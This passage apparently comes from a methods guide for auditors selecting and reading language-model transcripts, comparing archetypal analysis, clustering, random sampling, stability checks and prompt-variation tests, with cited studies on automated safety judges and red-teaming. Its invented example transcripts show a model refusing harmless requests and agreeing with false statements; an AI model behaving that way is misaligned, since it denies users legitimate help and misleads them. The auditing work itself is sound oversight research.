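"Diversity" here means differences between several systems' outputs for one text, so the selected texts may still resemble one another. Zouhar and colleagues treat a set's usefulness as the sum of its items' usefulness, which ignores overlap. They report that early attempts to model diversity between items didn't help. That is plausible for ranking, where similar items still add evidence about which system is better, but an auditor learns little from a second near-copy. Their best selector suggests that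 auditors of several models could usefully read the prompts on which the models behave most differently. However, a failure that all the models share would score low on that measure.

Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, compared ten methods of selecting test items for audio models, which take or produce speech. The full set had about 16,000 items from five benchmarks, covering 40 tasks. The researchers used the scores of 12 models to select items, then measured how well six other models' scores on the selection correlated with their scores on the full set. They repeated this 300 times for each selection size. A correlation of 1 means that the selection reproduces the differences between models perfectly.

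| Method | 10 items | 30 items | 50 items | 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across tasks | 0.559 | 0.784 | 0.856 | 0.959 |
| Items on which models differ most | 0.525 | 0.676 | 0.716 | 0.804 |
| Clusters based on prompt text | 0.466 | 0.781 | 0.877 | 0.936 |
| Clusters based on models' scores | 0.797 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.952 |
| Clusters based on scores, text, sound and audio format | 0.651 | 0.878 | 0.934 | 0.977 |

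The three cluster methods select the item nearest to each cluster's centre. Clustering by the models' scores was far better than random sampling at 10 items but slightly worse at 200. Clustering by prompt text was worse than random sampling at both sizes. These two methods differed only in their axes, so an auditor should probably consider the choice of axes before the choice of algorithm.

Random sampling was a strong baseline partly because it gave each task the same chance of supplying an item, however many items the task had. An auditor can likewise give each model or type of request an equal chance. Simply taking the items on which models differed most did worse than random sampling at every size in the table. Items that are high on one measure may be repetitive, which is also an objection to picking the points furthest from the average.

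A high correlation means that a selection preserves the differences between models' average scores, but it doesn't measure whether the selection includes rare failures. With 16,000 items, a disastrous reply to one of them changes a model's overall score by about one part in 16,000 on average, so a selection can omit it and still correlate almost perfectly. The full benchmark had limits too. Gan and colleagues collected 776 ratings from people who had ten-minute conversations with seven of the models, and both the full benchmark and the selections reached a correlation of only about 0.85 with those ratings. In written comments, people complained about long-winded answers and robotic speech, which the benchmarks didn't emphasise, so even a perfect summary of the scores would have underplayed those faults.

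### Selecting opinions to cover a range

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, studied how to choose a few opinions from an online consultation for a report, which is closer to an auditor's problem. Participants in these consultations write opinions and vote on some of the others. The data came from Remesh, a consultation platform, and covered six questions about protests, with 105 to 307 participants each. A model filled in the missing votes, so each opinion had a yes/no approval from every participant. The distance between two opinions was the share of participants who approved one but not the other.

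Their "coverage gap" is the largest distance from any unselected opinion to the nearest selected one, which is the k-centre criterion. One method added opinions step by step to minimise this gap. Others chose the opinions with the most approvals, or those with the highest approval in their least favourable political group. Another family of methods aimed to include an opinion representing each sufficiently large group with a shared preference. The comparison also included random selection, repeated 100 times.

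On the two most divisive questions, choosing the most approved opinions usually left the largest coverage gap, and it represented participants no better than random selection. When the list had two or three entries, methods that aimed at representation left the fewest people without an opinion they approved of. With somewhat longer lists, the method that minimised the coverage gap could represent participants better than some of those methods. No method was best on every measure. Hafid and colleagues found similar patterns in data from a UK citizens' assembly.

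The poor coverage of popular opinions is a reason for auditors not to read only typical cases. The coverage method's success is weaker evidence, because the study measured the gap in the same votes that the method had used. A small gap means that the selection covers the range of those votes, but opinions with identical votes can still make different arguments, just as transcripts with identical scores can contain different failures.

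The representation rule guarantees a group a place only if the group has at least $n/k$ members, where $n$ is the number of participants and $k$ is the number of places. In AISI's exercise, with 122 runs and time to read twelve, the threshold would be 10.2 runs. Even if all ten bad runs had shared one behaviour, they would have fallen just short of the guarantee.

### Cluster representatives as examples for a judge

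*AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses cluster representatives as examples for an automated judge, rather than as cases for people to read. The judge uses a record of an AI agent's actions to decide whether the agent behaved safely. A language model first labels each record with its setting, type of risk and type of behaviour. The system then turns the record and its labels into embeddings, clusters them, and selects the record nearest the centre of each cluster. For each selected record, the model writes an explanation of why the known verdict is right. When a new record comes in, the system gives the judge the three most similar examples to use in its decision.

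Luo and colleagues used R-Judge, a set of 564 labelled agent records. They changed only the clustering method and measured the judge's verdicts on the records not used as examples. F1, a score out of 100, falls when the judge misses unsafe records or raises false alarms.

| Clustering method | Examples | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no examples) | 0 | 82.3 | 81.2 |
| DBSCAN | 14 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
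| k-means | 24 | 88.1 | 87.0 |
| k-medoids | 24 | 89.7 | 86.8 |
| FINCH | 24 | 96.3 | 96.1 |

K-means and k-medoids perform too similarly to rank. K-medoids has the higher F1 and k-means the higher accuracy, and with about 540 test records the accuracy figures have a sampling error of roughly 1.5 points. FINCH's lead is much larger. FINCH links every record to its nearest neighbour, merges the linked groups, and repeats this on the groups' averages. Luo and colleagues also report an F1 of 85.1 for random selection, but there the judge saw three random examples from the 24 that FINCH had already chosen. The figure therefore shows how much retrieving similar examples helps, not how much clustering improves on random choice.

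FINCH can't put a record in a cluster by itself. Luo and colleagues accept this because they want common patterns that help with new records, and they consider isolated outliers less useful as examples. This is sensible for teaching a judge but bad for finding rare failures, since transcript B in the invented pool would always share a cluster with another transcript.

They also planted six records with false verdicts among the 564. None became an example, which they credit to the clustering. If clustering does filter out rare records, it would also hide six genuine failures from an auditor. But the result is only weak evidence that it does, because a random draw of 24 examples would also have missed all six 77% of the time.

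### The missing head-to-head test

None of these experiments measured how many failures a reader finds. No published audit of a language model seems to have compared archetypoids with cluster representatives on that measure, although one may exist outside the literature on archetypes. The argument for using archetypoids in audits is therefore based on geometry and on their record in other fields.

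A fair test would need a pool in which people had already labelled every failure, with the labels hidden from the selection methods. Luo and colleagues' benchmark, ASSEBench, could be a starting point because it contains 2,293 agent records with human-checked verdicts and risk types. Its builders balanced the collection, so experimenters would first have to remove most of the unsafe records to make failures rare.

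Every method should get the same behaviour vectors and select the same number of cases, K, with the comparison repeated at several values such as 6, 12 and 24. The test should include archetypoids, k-medoids, furthest-first selection, random sampling and the much simpler method of reading the cases that a judge scores as most harmful. If the simpler method does as well as archetypoids, an auditor who only wants failures can use it instead of geometric selection. The experimenters should also include some types of failure that no axis measures. Otherwise they would be testing the methods only in the conditions that most favour choosing extreme cases.

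The comparison should mainly measure how many distinct types of failure each selection contains, because an auditor learns less from twelve examples of one failure than from one example each of four different failures. Most of this can be done from the existing labels, without anyone reading the cases again. A smaller part should use human readers who don't know which method chose the cases, to test whether they notice the failures and how long they take.

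Random sampling would be easy to beat on this measure. If a pool of 1,000 records had ten types of failure with two records each, an auditor who drew twelve records at random would find 0.24 types on average, and about three times in four would find none. Archetypoids, furthest-first selection and the judge's ranking would be closer to one another in performance. Comparing them would take many pools, because one outlier found by luck could decide the result in any single pool.

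Archetypoids should do well if failures are extreme on the measured axes and K is large enough to reach the corners. Clustering should do better if failures form groups of a reasonable size, and furthest-first selection if they are isolated but lie between the corners. For failures that the axes don't capture at all, random sampling may be the best of the four. Without such a test, an auditor can only match the method to the question:

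| Audit question | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a behaviour occur that only a reader can recognise? | Random sample, balanced across models or tasks if they differ in size | Misses rare behaviour |
| Are the judge's scores reliable? | Random sample, scored again by people | Few checks on very high or low scores |
| What does ordinary behaviour look like? | k-medoids, reported with the cluster sizes | Treats an extreme case as a member of a milder group |
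| What are the extremes, and how do other cases relate to them? | Archetypoids, followed by a check that each one is a hull vertex | Favours common cases when K is small |
| Which cases are least like anything already read? | Furthest-first selection | Picks up scoring errors |
| What is the worst example of one named failure? | Sort by that score and read from the top | May return many near-copies |
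| On which prompts do several models behave differently? | Prompts with the most dissimilar outputs | Misses failures that all the models share |
| Is there a kind of failure that nobody has measured? | Random sample, then a new axis for anything it reveals | Needs many readings if the failure is rare |

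## How many cases to take, and whether the selection is stable

An auditor who uses archetypoids still has to choose how many to select (K), and reading time sets the upper limit. If a 10,000-word transcript takes forty minutes to read, the auditor can read ten in a seven-hour day. If four of those are chosen at random, K can be at most six.

Within that limit, the auditor should use any prior knowledge of the pool's structure to set K, as Moliner and Epifanio (2018) advise in *Robust multivariate and functional archetypal analysis with application to financial time series*. An auditor who expects five kinds of failure, plus ordinary good behaviour, could reasonably start at six. Without such knowledge, the auditor has to choose K from the data, and Alcacer and colleagues say that there is no universally accepted method for doing this.

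### The elbow of the error curve

According to Bolós and colleagues, the most widely used method in practice is to plot the RSS against K and stop at the elbow, the point after which more archetypes reduce the RSS only slightly. *Probabilistic Archetypal Analysis* uses this method, with ten random starts for each number of archetypes from 2 to 15, but describes the choice as "ad hoc and subjective".

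Choosing the elbow takes judgement because the method doesn't define "slightly", and the answer can depend on the range of K plotted. For example, a curve proportional to 1/K has exactly the same shape from K = 1 to 10 as from K = 10 to 100, so it will seem to bend at about 3 in the first plot and about 30 in the second.

Some data do have a clear elbow. *Finding Archetypal Spaces Using Neural Networks* (2019) generated data from two, three, four or five archetypes and fitted models with one to eight. Each time, the error stopped falling at the true number. But these data were generated as mixtures of a few extremes, and an auditor can't assume that transcripts are such mixtures.

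For an audit, the bigger problem is that a rare behaviour hardly affects the curve. Suppose the invented pool also contains one real transcript at (10, 10), where the model refuses everything harmless and agrees with everything false. The best archetypoids then have an RSS of 2,432 for one case, 984 for two, 50 for three and 0 for four. Most people would put the elbow at three, since the fourth case removes only 2% of the original error. They would then select A, B and C and miss the worst transcript in the pool.

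### Penalties and held-out data

An information criterion replaces the eye with a formula that charges for each extra archetype. Alcacer and colleagues give one that Suleman adapted to archetypal analysis in 2017:

$$v(K) = \ln\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{NM}\right) + \frac{2(2K-1)}{\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\tilde X}\,\Sigma_X^{-1}\big)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, $M$ is the number of axes, and $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_{\tilde X}$ are the covariance matrices of the cases and of their approximations. The first term falls as the fit improves and the second rises with $K$, so the auditor looks for the $K$ with the lowest total. The trace measures how much of the original spread the approximations keep, and it equals $M$ when they are perfect.

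With twelve axes and a trace already close to 12, one more archetype adds about 4/12 to the penalty. The archetype is worth adding only if it cuts the remaining RSS by more than 28%, and a single rare transcript in a large pool seldom does that. The formula is undefined if one axis is a weighted sum of others, because $\Sigma_X$ then has no inverse. It is also useless on the invented pool, because the RSS reaches zero and the logarithm goes to minus infinity.

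Wedenborg and colleagues propose testing the archetypes on cases that the fit hasn't seen. They fit the model to part of the data and score the rest by

$$\mathcal{L}(K) = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{test}} \log\Big[\frac{1}{N_{\text{train}}}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{train}} p(x_i \mid r_j)\Big]$$

where $r_j$ is the mixture that approximates training case $j$. A held-out case scores well if it is likely under at least some of those mixtures. On artificial data built from five archetypes, this score peaked at K = 5 at all six noise levels tested, while the variance explained kept rising beyond five. On real data it chose 10 archetypes for blood-cancer mutations, 40 for gene activity in blood cells and 2 for the human microbiome. Wedenborg and colleagues checked those three choices only by asking whether the archetypes made sense, and they warn that the score is unreliable on small samples.

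This is probably the best-founded of the criteria, but it cannot justify an extra archetype for a one-off failure. If a behaviour occurs once in the pool, it is either in the training part, where an archetype for it predicts no held-out case, or in the held-out part, where it isn't used to fit the archetypes. All these criteria estimate how many extremes are needed to describe most of the pool, so an auditor looking for rare failures should treat the result as a minimum and use any spare reading time to examine more cases.

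### When a selection has to grow

The best set of K cases need not contain the best smaller set, so an auditor who extends an audit later may have to replace transcripts already read. *Biarchetype analysis* (2023) points out that different values of K may reveal different structure in the data, which is useful for exploring data but awkward for an audit.

Suppose a pool has five transcripts, at (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10), (10, 10) and (10, 5). The best three are (0, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 5), with an RSS of 40, because (10, 5) lies midway between the two corners on its side. The best four are the four corners, with an RSS of 0. An auditor who goes from three cases to four therefore has to drop (10, 5) and read two new transcripts.

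If the auditor keeps the first three and adds the best available fourth, the RSS is 20. That may be acceptable, since the auditor then has one transcript to read instead of two. The constrained method of Bolós and colleagues can keep the first three and choose a fourth if the auditor puts each transcript already read in its own subset and requires one representative from each subset. Adding or removing an archetype without refitting everything is an open problem, according to Alcacer and colleagues.

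Whichever route the auditor takes, a dropped transcript is still evidence, so any failure in (10, 5) belongs in the audit report. The auditor needs to replace only the mixture weights, because every transcript's weights now refer to a different set of extremes.

### A procedure for checking stability

A selection is stable if repeating the analysis gives much the same result. The auditor can check this as follows:

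1. For each K under consideration, fit the model from many random starts and record the RSS of each fit.
2. Compare the mixture weights from each pair of fits using normalised mutual information (NMI).
3. Compare the archetypes, or the selected cases, using a similarity score.
4. Draw bootstrap resamples, which are new pools of the same size drawn from the original with replacement. Fit each one and count how often each selected case comes back.
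5. Prefer the largest K within the reading budget for which both scores stay high.

Alcacer and colleagues suggest plotting the average loss from step 1 with error bars. Wide bars mean the result depends heavily on the starting point. Narrow bars are less informative, because fits with the same loss can have different archetypes. For example, when the auditor of the invented pool merges duplicate vectors, two pairs of transcripts have the same loss. The pairs have no transcript in common, but the error bars would show no variation.

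NMI compares the weights of two fits, $S$ and $S'$. The calculation starts with a table $P$ of how strongly archetype $k$ in one fit goes with archetype $k'$ in the other:

$$P = \tfrac{1}{N} S^\top S', \qquad \mathrm{MI}(S,S') = \sum_{k,k'} p_{kk'} \log \frac{p_{kk'}}{p_{k\cdot}\, p_{\cdot k'}}$$

$$\mathrm{NMI}(S,S') = \frac{2\,\mathrm{MI}(S,S')}{\mathrm{MI}(S,S) + \mathrm{MI}(S',S')}$$

The dots stand for row and column totals. A value of 1 means the two fits describe the cases in the same way, even if they number the archetypes differently. A value near 0 means knowing a case's weights in one fit barely helps predict its weights in the other.

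Formulas for NMI vary, and Wedenborg and colleagues print one that divides by the entropies of the archetypes' average weights. Under that formula, even a fit compared with itself scores below 1 unless every case belongs wholly to one archetype. For A, B and C in the invented pool, a perfect repeat scores 1 by the first formula and about 0.02 by this one. The values near 1 that they report for mixed data presumably come from something like the first formula. An auditor who gets a low score should first check which formula the software uses.

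The similarity score compares the archetypes themselves. It matches each archetype in $A$ with a nearby one in $A'$ and averages the squared distances to get $\bar d^2$. It then divides by $\bar\sigma_X^2$, the variance of the pool summed over all axes:

$$\mathrm{sim}(A, A') = 1 - \frac{\bar d^2}{\bar\sigma_X^2}$$

Identical sets score 1. A score of 0 means that matched archetypes are as far apart as a typical case is from the average, and scores can be negative. In the invented pool, comparing A, B and C with (2, 2), B and C gives 0.62, and comparing A, B and C with the three medoids gives −1.3. Comparing the two tied pairs with each other gives only 0.10, although their RSS was identical.

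The bootstrap shows how much the selection depends on particular cases. Two resamples contain different cases, so the auditor has to compute weights for the original pool from each resample's archetypes before using NMI.

Rare cases look unstable in a bootstrap even when they are real. Any single transcript is missing from 37% of resamples, so B can be selected in at most 63% of them. An auditor should compare a one-off case's selection rate with 63% instead of 100%. A, B and C all appear together in only a quarter of resamples, and when B is missing, a transcript at (6, 2) can take its place. If a corner has three near-identical transcripts, at least one of them appears in 95% of resamples.

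### Analyses in which stability limited K

Alcacer and colleagues apply these checks to an image of a landscape in Indiana, measured at 200 wavelengths for each of 21,025 pixels. They compared the variance explained, the NMI and the similarity score over a range of K, and found that six was the largest number of archetypes with reliable solutions. They interpreted the six as distinct spectral profiles that mix in different parts of the image. In their analysis of US Congress votes, the limit was four, even though the variance explained kept increasing with K.

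In a chemistry example, the samples were mixtures of three alcohols in known proportions. The three-archetype fit was reliable, and its weights matched the true concentrations well.

Wedenborg and colleagues found that fits became less stable when K was too high. On their artificial data, built from five archetypes, NMI was close to 1 at K = 5. At K = 15 it fell to about 0.85 to 0.90 for continuous data and to as low as 0.60 to 0.65 for categorical data. Three fitting algorithms gave similar values, so the drop probably came from fitting more archetypes than the data contained. If an auditor's fits agree up to six archetypes but not at ten, reading six extreme cases and four random ones would probably be better than reading ten extreme ones.

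### Outliers and scoring errors

A scoring error can pass all of these checks. If the error places one case far outside the rest of the pool, every random start may select that case, and the repeated fits will agree perfectly.

Suppose a missing decimal point turns a refusal score of 4.0 into 40, which adds a case at (40, 0) to the invented pool. The best three archetypoids are now A, C and the faulty case, with an RSS of 0. B drops out because its scores equal three-quarters of A plus a quarter of the faulty case. B is also no longer a hull vertex, so an auditor who listed every vertex would miss it too. The error also raises the standard deviation of the refusal scores from 1.9 to 2.8, so dividing by it would shrink every genuine difference in refusal by about a third.

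A range check catches this error, because the scale stops at 10. It wouldn't catch a garbled transcript that the judge wrongly scores (10, 10). If that transcript replaces the first error in the pool, A, B and C are still the best three, and the transcript takes the fourth place if K is 4. The auditor then wastes one reading but misses no real extreme. An error does more damage when it lies beyond a real corner in the same direction, because it can keep that corner from being selected.

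In both examples the auditor reads the faulty transcript, sees that the score is wrong and can correct it, but B returns only when the auditor runs the selection again.

The bootstrap doesn't test for wrong scores either, because it resamples the cases without changing their scores. Having the judge rescore the most extreme cases is a more direct check, and it takes little extra work for a few dozen transcripts.

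### Robust loss functions

Squared error gives distant cases a large influence, because doubling a distance quadruples its contribution. Robust versions of archetypal analysis replace the square with a function that grows more slowly. Two common choices for a case at distance $r$ from its mixture are the Huber loss and Tukey's bisquare:

$$\rho_{H}(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 r^2 & r \le c \\ c\,r - \tfrac12 c^2 & r > c \end{cases} \qquad \rho_{B}(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{c^2}{6}\big[1 - (1 - r^2/c^2)^3\big] & r \le c \\ \tfrac{c^2}{6} & r > c \end{cases}$$

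The user sets the cutoff $c$, beyond which the Huber loss grows linearly and the bisquare loss stops growing. Alcacer and colleagues say the bisquare handles extreme outliers better. Moliner and Epifanio used it in their robust method, which they applied to share prices from 496 companies.

A robust loss can keep a faulty case out of the selection. Suppose the faulty case is at (30, 30) and K is 3. Under squared error, the best selection is the faulty case, A and either B or C, with a total loss of 850. Selecting A, B and C gives 1,250, all from the faulty case. Under the Huber loss with $c = 2$, selecting A, B and C gives 69 and the selection with the faulty case gives 378, so the best selection is now the three real corners.

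However, a robust loss can't fix the selection with (40, 0), because A, C and the faulty case then reproduce every transcript exactly. Their total loss is zero under squared error, Huber or bisquare, and no other selection can have a lower loss.

The main objection to using robust archetypal analysis in audits is that it can discount real extreme cases as well as garbled ones. Moliner and Epifanio describe its aim as finding the archetypes of the large majority of the data, not of all of it. This makes sense for a broad picture of the stock market, but an auditor is often looking for the cases outside that majority. A transcript at (10, 10) is 7.1 from the triangle of A, B and C. With $c = 2$, half its squared distance is 25, its Huber loss is 12.1 and its bisquare loss is 0.67, which is also the bisquare loss of a case only 2 away. These figures are the same whether the transcript is garbled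 or shows the worst behaviour in the pool.

The auditor should therefore read an outlier before reducing its influence. Outliers are easy to find. A far-out case is either selected, so the auditor reads it anyway, or lies far from its mixture, so the auditor can find it by sorting the unselected cases by that distance. The mixture weights can also help to find outliers. Alcacer and colleagues give a toy example with ten points on a line and one off it. A nearest-neighbour detector found the odd point only after they had described the points by their weights on three archetypes.

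A real outlier should keep its full influence. If an outlier's score is wrong, the auditor can correct the score and refit. If the text is garbled, the auditor can remove the case and record the removal. A robust loss is more useful when there are too many suspect cases to read, and the auditor should then note in the report that the selection may leave out rare behaviour.

### Symptoms and likely causes

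| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The RSS varies widely between random starts | Some fits are stuck in local minima | More starts, keeping the fit with the lowest RSS |
| The RSS is the same but the selected cases differ | Near-copies, a tie, or K set too high | Compare scores instead of case numbers, then lower K |
| Similarity is high but NMI is low | K exceeds the number of axes by more than one, so the weights aren't unique | Keep the cases and ignore the weights, or lower K |
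| A case is selected from every start but in about 63% of resamples | A corner that rests on one transcript | Read it and score it again |
| A case is selected in far fewer than 63% of resamples | A close competitor among the other cases | Read both |
| One selected case is far beyond all the others on one axis | A scoring or unit error | Check the score, correct it and refit, since it may be hiding a real corner |
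| A selected case is unreadable | The judge gave extreme scores to broken text | Remove it, record the removal and refit |
| The RSS curve has no elbow | No small set of extremes describes the pool | Set K by reading time and stability |
| One unselected case is very far from its mixture | A rare behaviour that K is too small to include, or an error | Read it before changing the loss function |

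## Reading the selected cases and building tests from them

The auditor now has to turn a handful of case numbers into statements about the model. For each case, the auditor writes a short label, checks it on transcripts nobody has read yet, and runs new prompts to find out what caused the behaviour.

### A reading procedure

1. Read the raw transcript before its scores, and write down what the model did.
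2. Look at the scores. If they don't match the notes, either the judge made a mistake or the axes leave something out.
3. Read a few of the case's nearest neighbours, then a selected case from the opposite extreme.
4. Write a label of one sentence.
5. Give a second reader the label and some pairs of unread cases. In each pair, one case has a high mixture weight on the archetypoid and the other has a low one. The second reader says which is which.
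6. Revise a label that fails and test it on new pairs. Drop it if it fails again.

Suppose that in transcript B of the invented pool, a user asks how to kill a frozen program on a colleague's computer, and the model refuses this and every later question. A reader who already knew that B scored 10 for refusal would probably just write "refuses everything", while someone who read the transcript before seeing the score would be more likely to wonder whether the model took "kill" literally.

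The neighbours help the reader separate the pattern from incidental details. If the transcripts at (6, 2) contain refusals about recipes and homework, the pattern is not specific to computers. For the opposite extreme, A is a better choice than C, even though C is further away, because A differs from B only in refusal. C also differs in agreeing with false statements, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

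With 20 pairs, a second reader who guesses has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, so 15 is a reasonable pass mark. But the chance that at least one useless label passes by luck rises with the number of useless labels tested, reaching 22% with twelve.

How hard the test is depends on the pairs. Some useful precautions come from research in which language models write and test labels for SAE features. *DECODE* (2026) draws five example texts from each of four bands of activation strength, so the label writer sees weak examples as well as strong ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses separate texts for writing and testing labels, and has two models test each other's labels. It also adds near misses, which are texts that activate a similar feature but not the one in question. For B, a near miss would be a transcript in which the model refused a harmful request,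 which fits the label "refuses requests" but not "refuses harmless requests".

A plausible label can also be too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature with a published label about web development instructions. New texts written from that label didn't activate the feature at all, because it responded to a much narrower topic, the programming language Dart. An auditor can check a label the same way, by writing a few new prompts from it and seeing whether the model behaves as expected.

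One round of testing is not enough to rank labels. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much label scores for SAE features change when the features stay the same. The most stable of their four tests, which asks a model to predict which texts activate the feature, is also the closest to the pair test. They used a reliability measure that is 1 when all the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features. On the two language models they studied, reliability was 0.82 and 0.93 when they reworded the labels, but 0.18 and 0.07 when they drew different example texts. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with those on another about as much as expected by chance. An auditor should therefore test each label on at least two separate draws of unread cases, and worry less about the exact wording.

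### Whether extreme cases are easier to interpret

One argument for reading extreme cases is that people understand them more easily. The closest experiments come from research on image networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine images that strongly activated one part of a network and nine that activated it least, then asked them which of two new photos would activate it strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants were right 92% of the time when the examples were real photos and 82% when the examples were synthetic images designed to produce the strongest response.

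In a second experiment, a single strongly activating photo gave 73% accuracy, while nine photos from each end gave 91%. This supports reading real cases together with their neighbours and an opposite extreme. However, the experiments didn't compare extreme photos with typical ones, so they can't show that an archetypoid is easier to understand than a medoid.

Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that the new photos were also extremes, which made the task easier. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the work to nine image models and more than 130,000 responses. People were about 80% accurate with real photos, again better than with synthetic images, but accuracy fell sharply when the test photos were less extreme. Extreme examples seem to help people recognise other extremes much more than they help with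 ordinary cases. In an audit, a label that works on transcripts with a 90% weight on B may fail on those with 40%, so the pairs should include both.

Extreme examples can also suggest a meaning that doesn't hold in other data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from Quora were all questions about the meaning of a song. The same neuron's top sentences from Wikipedia described dated historical events, and those from novels described people handling objects. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron.

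Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this partly to the datasets, which each cover only a narrow range of sentences. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so a neuron's top sentences can share a topic even if the neuron doesn't track that topic in general. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others, which had accounted for 48% of that dataset's top activations, so a few unusual sentences don't explain it. Readers' willingness to see patterns did contribute. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but at least one of them also saw a pattern in 15 of 29 random sets.

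An auditor's pool is also a single dataset, so a label that passes on transcripts from one month or one product may describe what those users asked about rather than what the model tends to do. Testing the label on a second pool, such as another month's logs, is better than testing it on more pairs from the first. This risk is probably lower when the axes are judge scores, because the auditor then knows what makes a case extreme and only has to explain why it happened.

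### How auditors form hypotheses

Building a test from a labelled case requires a guess about what caused the model's behaviour, because the label only describes the case. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) watched six experienced researchers look for mistakes in a program that classifies text as positive or negative. Sometimes the researchers started from known weaknesses of language models, such as trouble with negation and sarcasm, and wrote groups of tests for each. Other times they started from a single surprising mistake. One researcher found that the program rated "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, and guessed that a cheerful first half outweighs an unhappy second half.

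The auditor can test a guess like this by turning the sentence into a template that keeps one half and varies the other. Rastogi and colleagues built such templates into their auditing tool and used a language model to fill in the blanks. They also let users mark an answer "Not sure" instead of pass or fail. Users chose this option for questions such as whether the iPhone is better than Android phones, where nobody had specified what a good answer would be. An auditor reading extreme cases will need the same option, because some cases will show a gap in the standard rather than a failure of the model.

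People without this experience also vary prompts. In a preliminary study for *WeAudit* (2025), Deng, Wang and colleagues asked eleven members of the public to look for bias in an image generator. One participant moved from "An African man and his car" to versions set in the US and in Africa, to see whether the location changed the car. All eleven found it helpful to see results side by side. Most didn't draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to, although they noticed more in pictures of places and jobs they knew. An auditor choosing a second reader for a transcript about nursing could therefore look for a nurse.

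AI help makes auditors more productive but less independent. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, had 71 people probe a shopping assistant with and without AI support. With support, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and participants tried a wider range of approaches. But the AI's suggestions steered what they tried next, and they often accepted its verdicts and draft reports with few changes. This is another reason to read the raw case first and to hide the judge's verdict from the second reader.

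### Changing one feature at a time

Reading a selected case can't show what caused the behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this point about explaining network components from their top examples, which show only what occurs together. An auditor can test a possible cause by changing one feature of the prompt, keeping everything else the same, and running it again.

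The auditor first reruns the original prompt unchanged. An auditor picks an extreme case partly because of how that run happened to turn out, so repeat runs will tend to be less extreme. If B's prompt produces a refusal in only one run out of 20, B was a rare outcome, and the later tests will need many more runs. The auditor should compare the results of each changed prompt with the reruns, not with B's original score.

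Suppose three features of B's first request might matter. The auditor runs each version 20 times, with these invented results:

| Version | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original request | 18 |
| "Stop" instead of "kill" | 3 |
| The user's own computer instead of a colleague's | 15 |
| No mention of urgency | 18 |

The word "kill" clearly matters. The drop from 18 to 15 is much weaker evidence that ownership matters, because a gap at least that large would arise about 41% of the time if ownership made no difference.

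Removing one feature at a time can miss causes that are each sufficient on their own. If either the word "kill" or the mention of the colleague's computer were enough to make the model refuse, removing only one would not stop the refusal, and neither would appear to cause it. The auditor should therefore also start from an ordinary request that the model answers and add each feature on its own. With three features, the auditor can practically test all eight combinations, which takes 160 runs at 20 runs each. With ten features there are 1,024 combinations, so the auditor has to remove and add single features, then test the few combinations that look suspicious.

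In a long conversation or an agent run, the auditor can replay everything up to one message, change that message, and let the model continue. The exact prompts and settings are worth saving, because the practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to test fixes by repeating attacks that had succeeded.

### Changing only the user

Some tests check whether a model's replies depend on who the user appears to be. Park and colleagues include pairs of requests that differ only in a stated user characteristic, so any consistent difference in the replies comes from that characteristic. Its effect is harder to isolate in systems that adapt to a user's history, because people of different ages or from different places also behave differently.

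Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, used simulated users to separate the two. They ran 1,120 accounts on X, the social network, for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account according to one of 14 written personas, deciding which posts to like and whom to follow. Each persona had 80 accounts, which the researchers divided at random between a baseline and three variants. The variants changed only the age, gender or location that the platform could see. For persona $p$, the effect of changing one visible attribute is

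$$\text{effect}_p = \bar{Y}_{p,\,\text{variant}} - \bar{Y}_{p,\,\text{baseline}}$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the average of some measure of what the accounts saw, such as the share of toxic posts.

Averaged over all personas, most effects were indistinguishable from zero, but the same change could increase a kind of content for one persona and reduce it for another. About twice as many effects on single personas were statistically significant as chance would produce, so perhaps half of the significant ones are false positives. The overall evidence that personas differ is stronger than the evidence for an effect on any one persona.

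Opposite effects can cancel out in the same way when an auditor varies prompts. If mentioning a user's age makes the model more cautious in B's conversation and less cautious in C's, the average over both will show no effect. The auditor should make each change in several selected cases and report the results case by case.

### Blends that the pool lacks

The auditor can also use the selected cases to find gaps in the pool, by computing the halfway point between each pair and measuring its distance to the nearest real case. In the invented pool, the halfway points between A and B and between A and C are each 2.2 from the nearest transcript. The halfway point between B and C, at (5, 5), is 2.8 from the nearest transcript, so the pool covers a blend of B and C least. Twelve selected cases give 66 pairs to rank.

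To fill the gap, the auditor writes a conversation that combines the features behind both extremes. For B and C, the user might state something false and then ask a harmless question containing the word "kill". The model could correct the user and answer the question, refuse to answer, or agree with the falsehood and then refuse.

A prompt that combines halves of two conversations may not produce scores halfway between theirs. If the model shows both behaviours fully, the new transcript scores (10, 10), which is worse than either source conversation and far outside the hull of the original pool. The auditor should score each new transcript like any other but keep it in a separate pool, so that no one later counts it as evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

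### Filling a grid with generated cases

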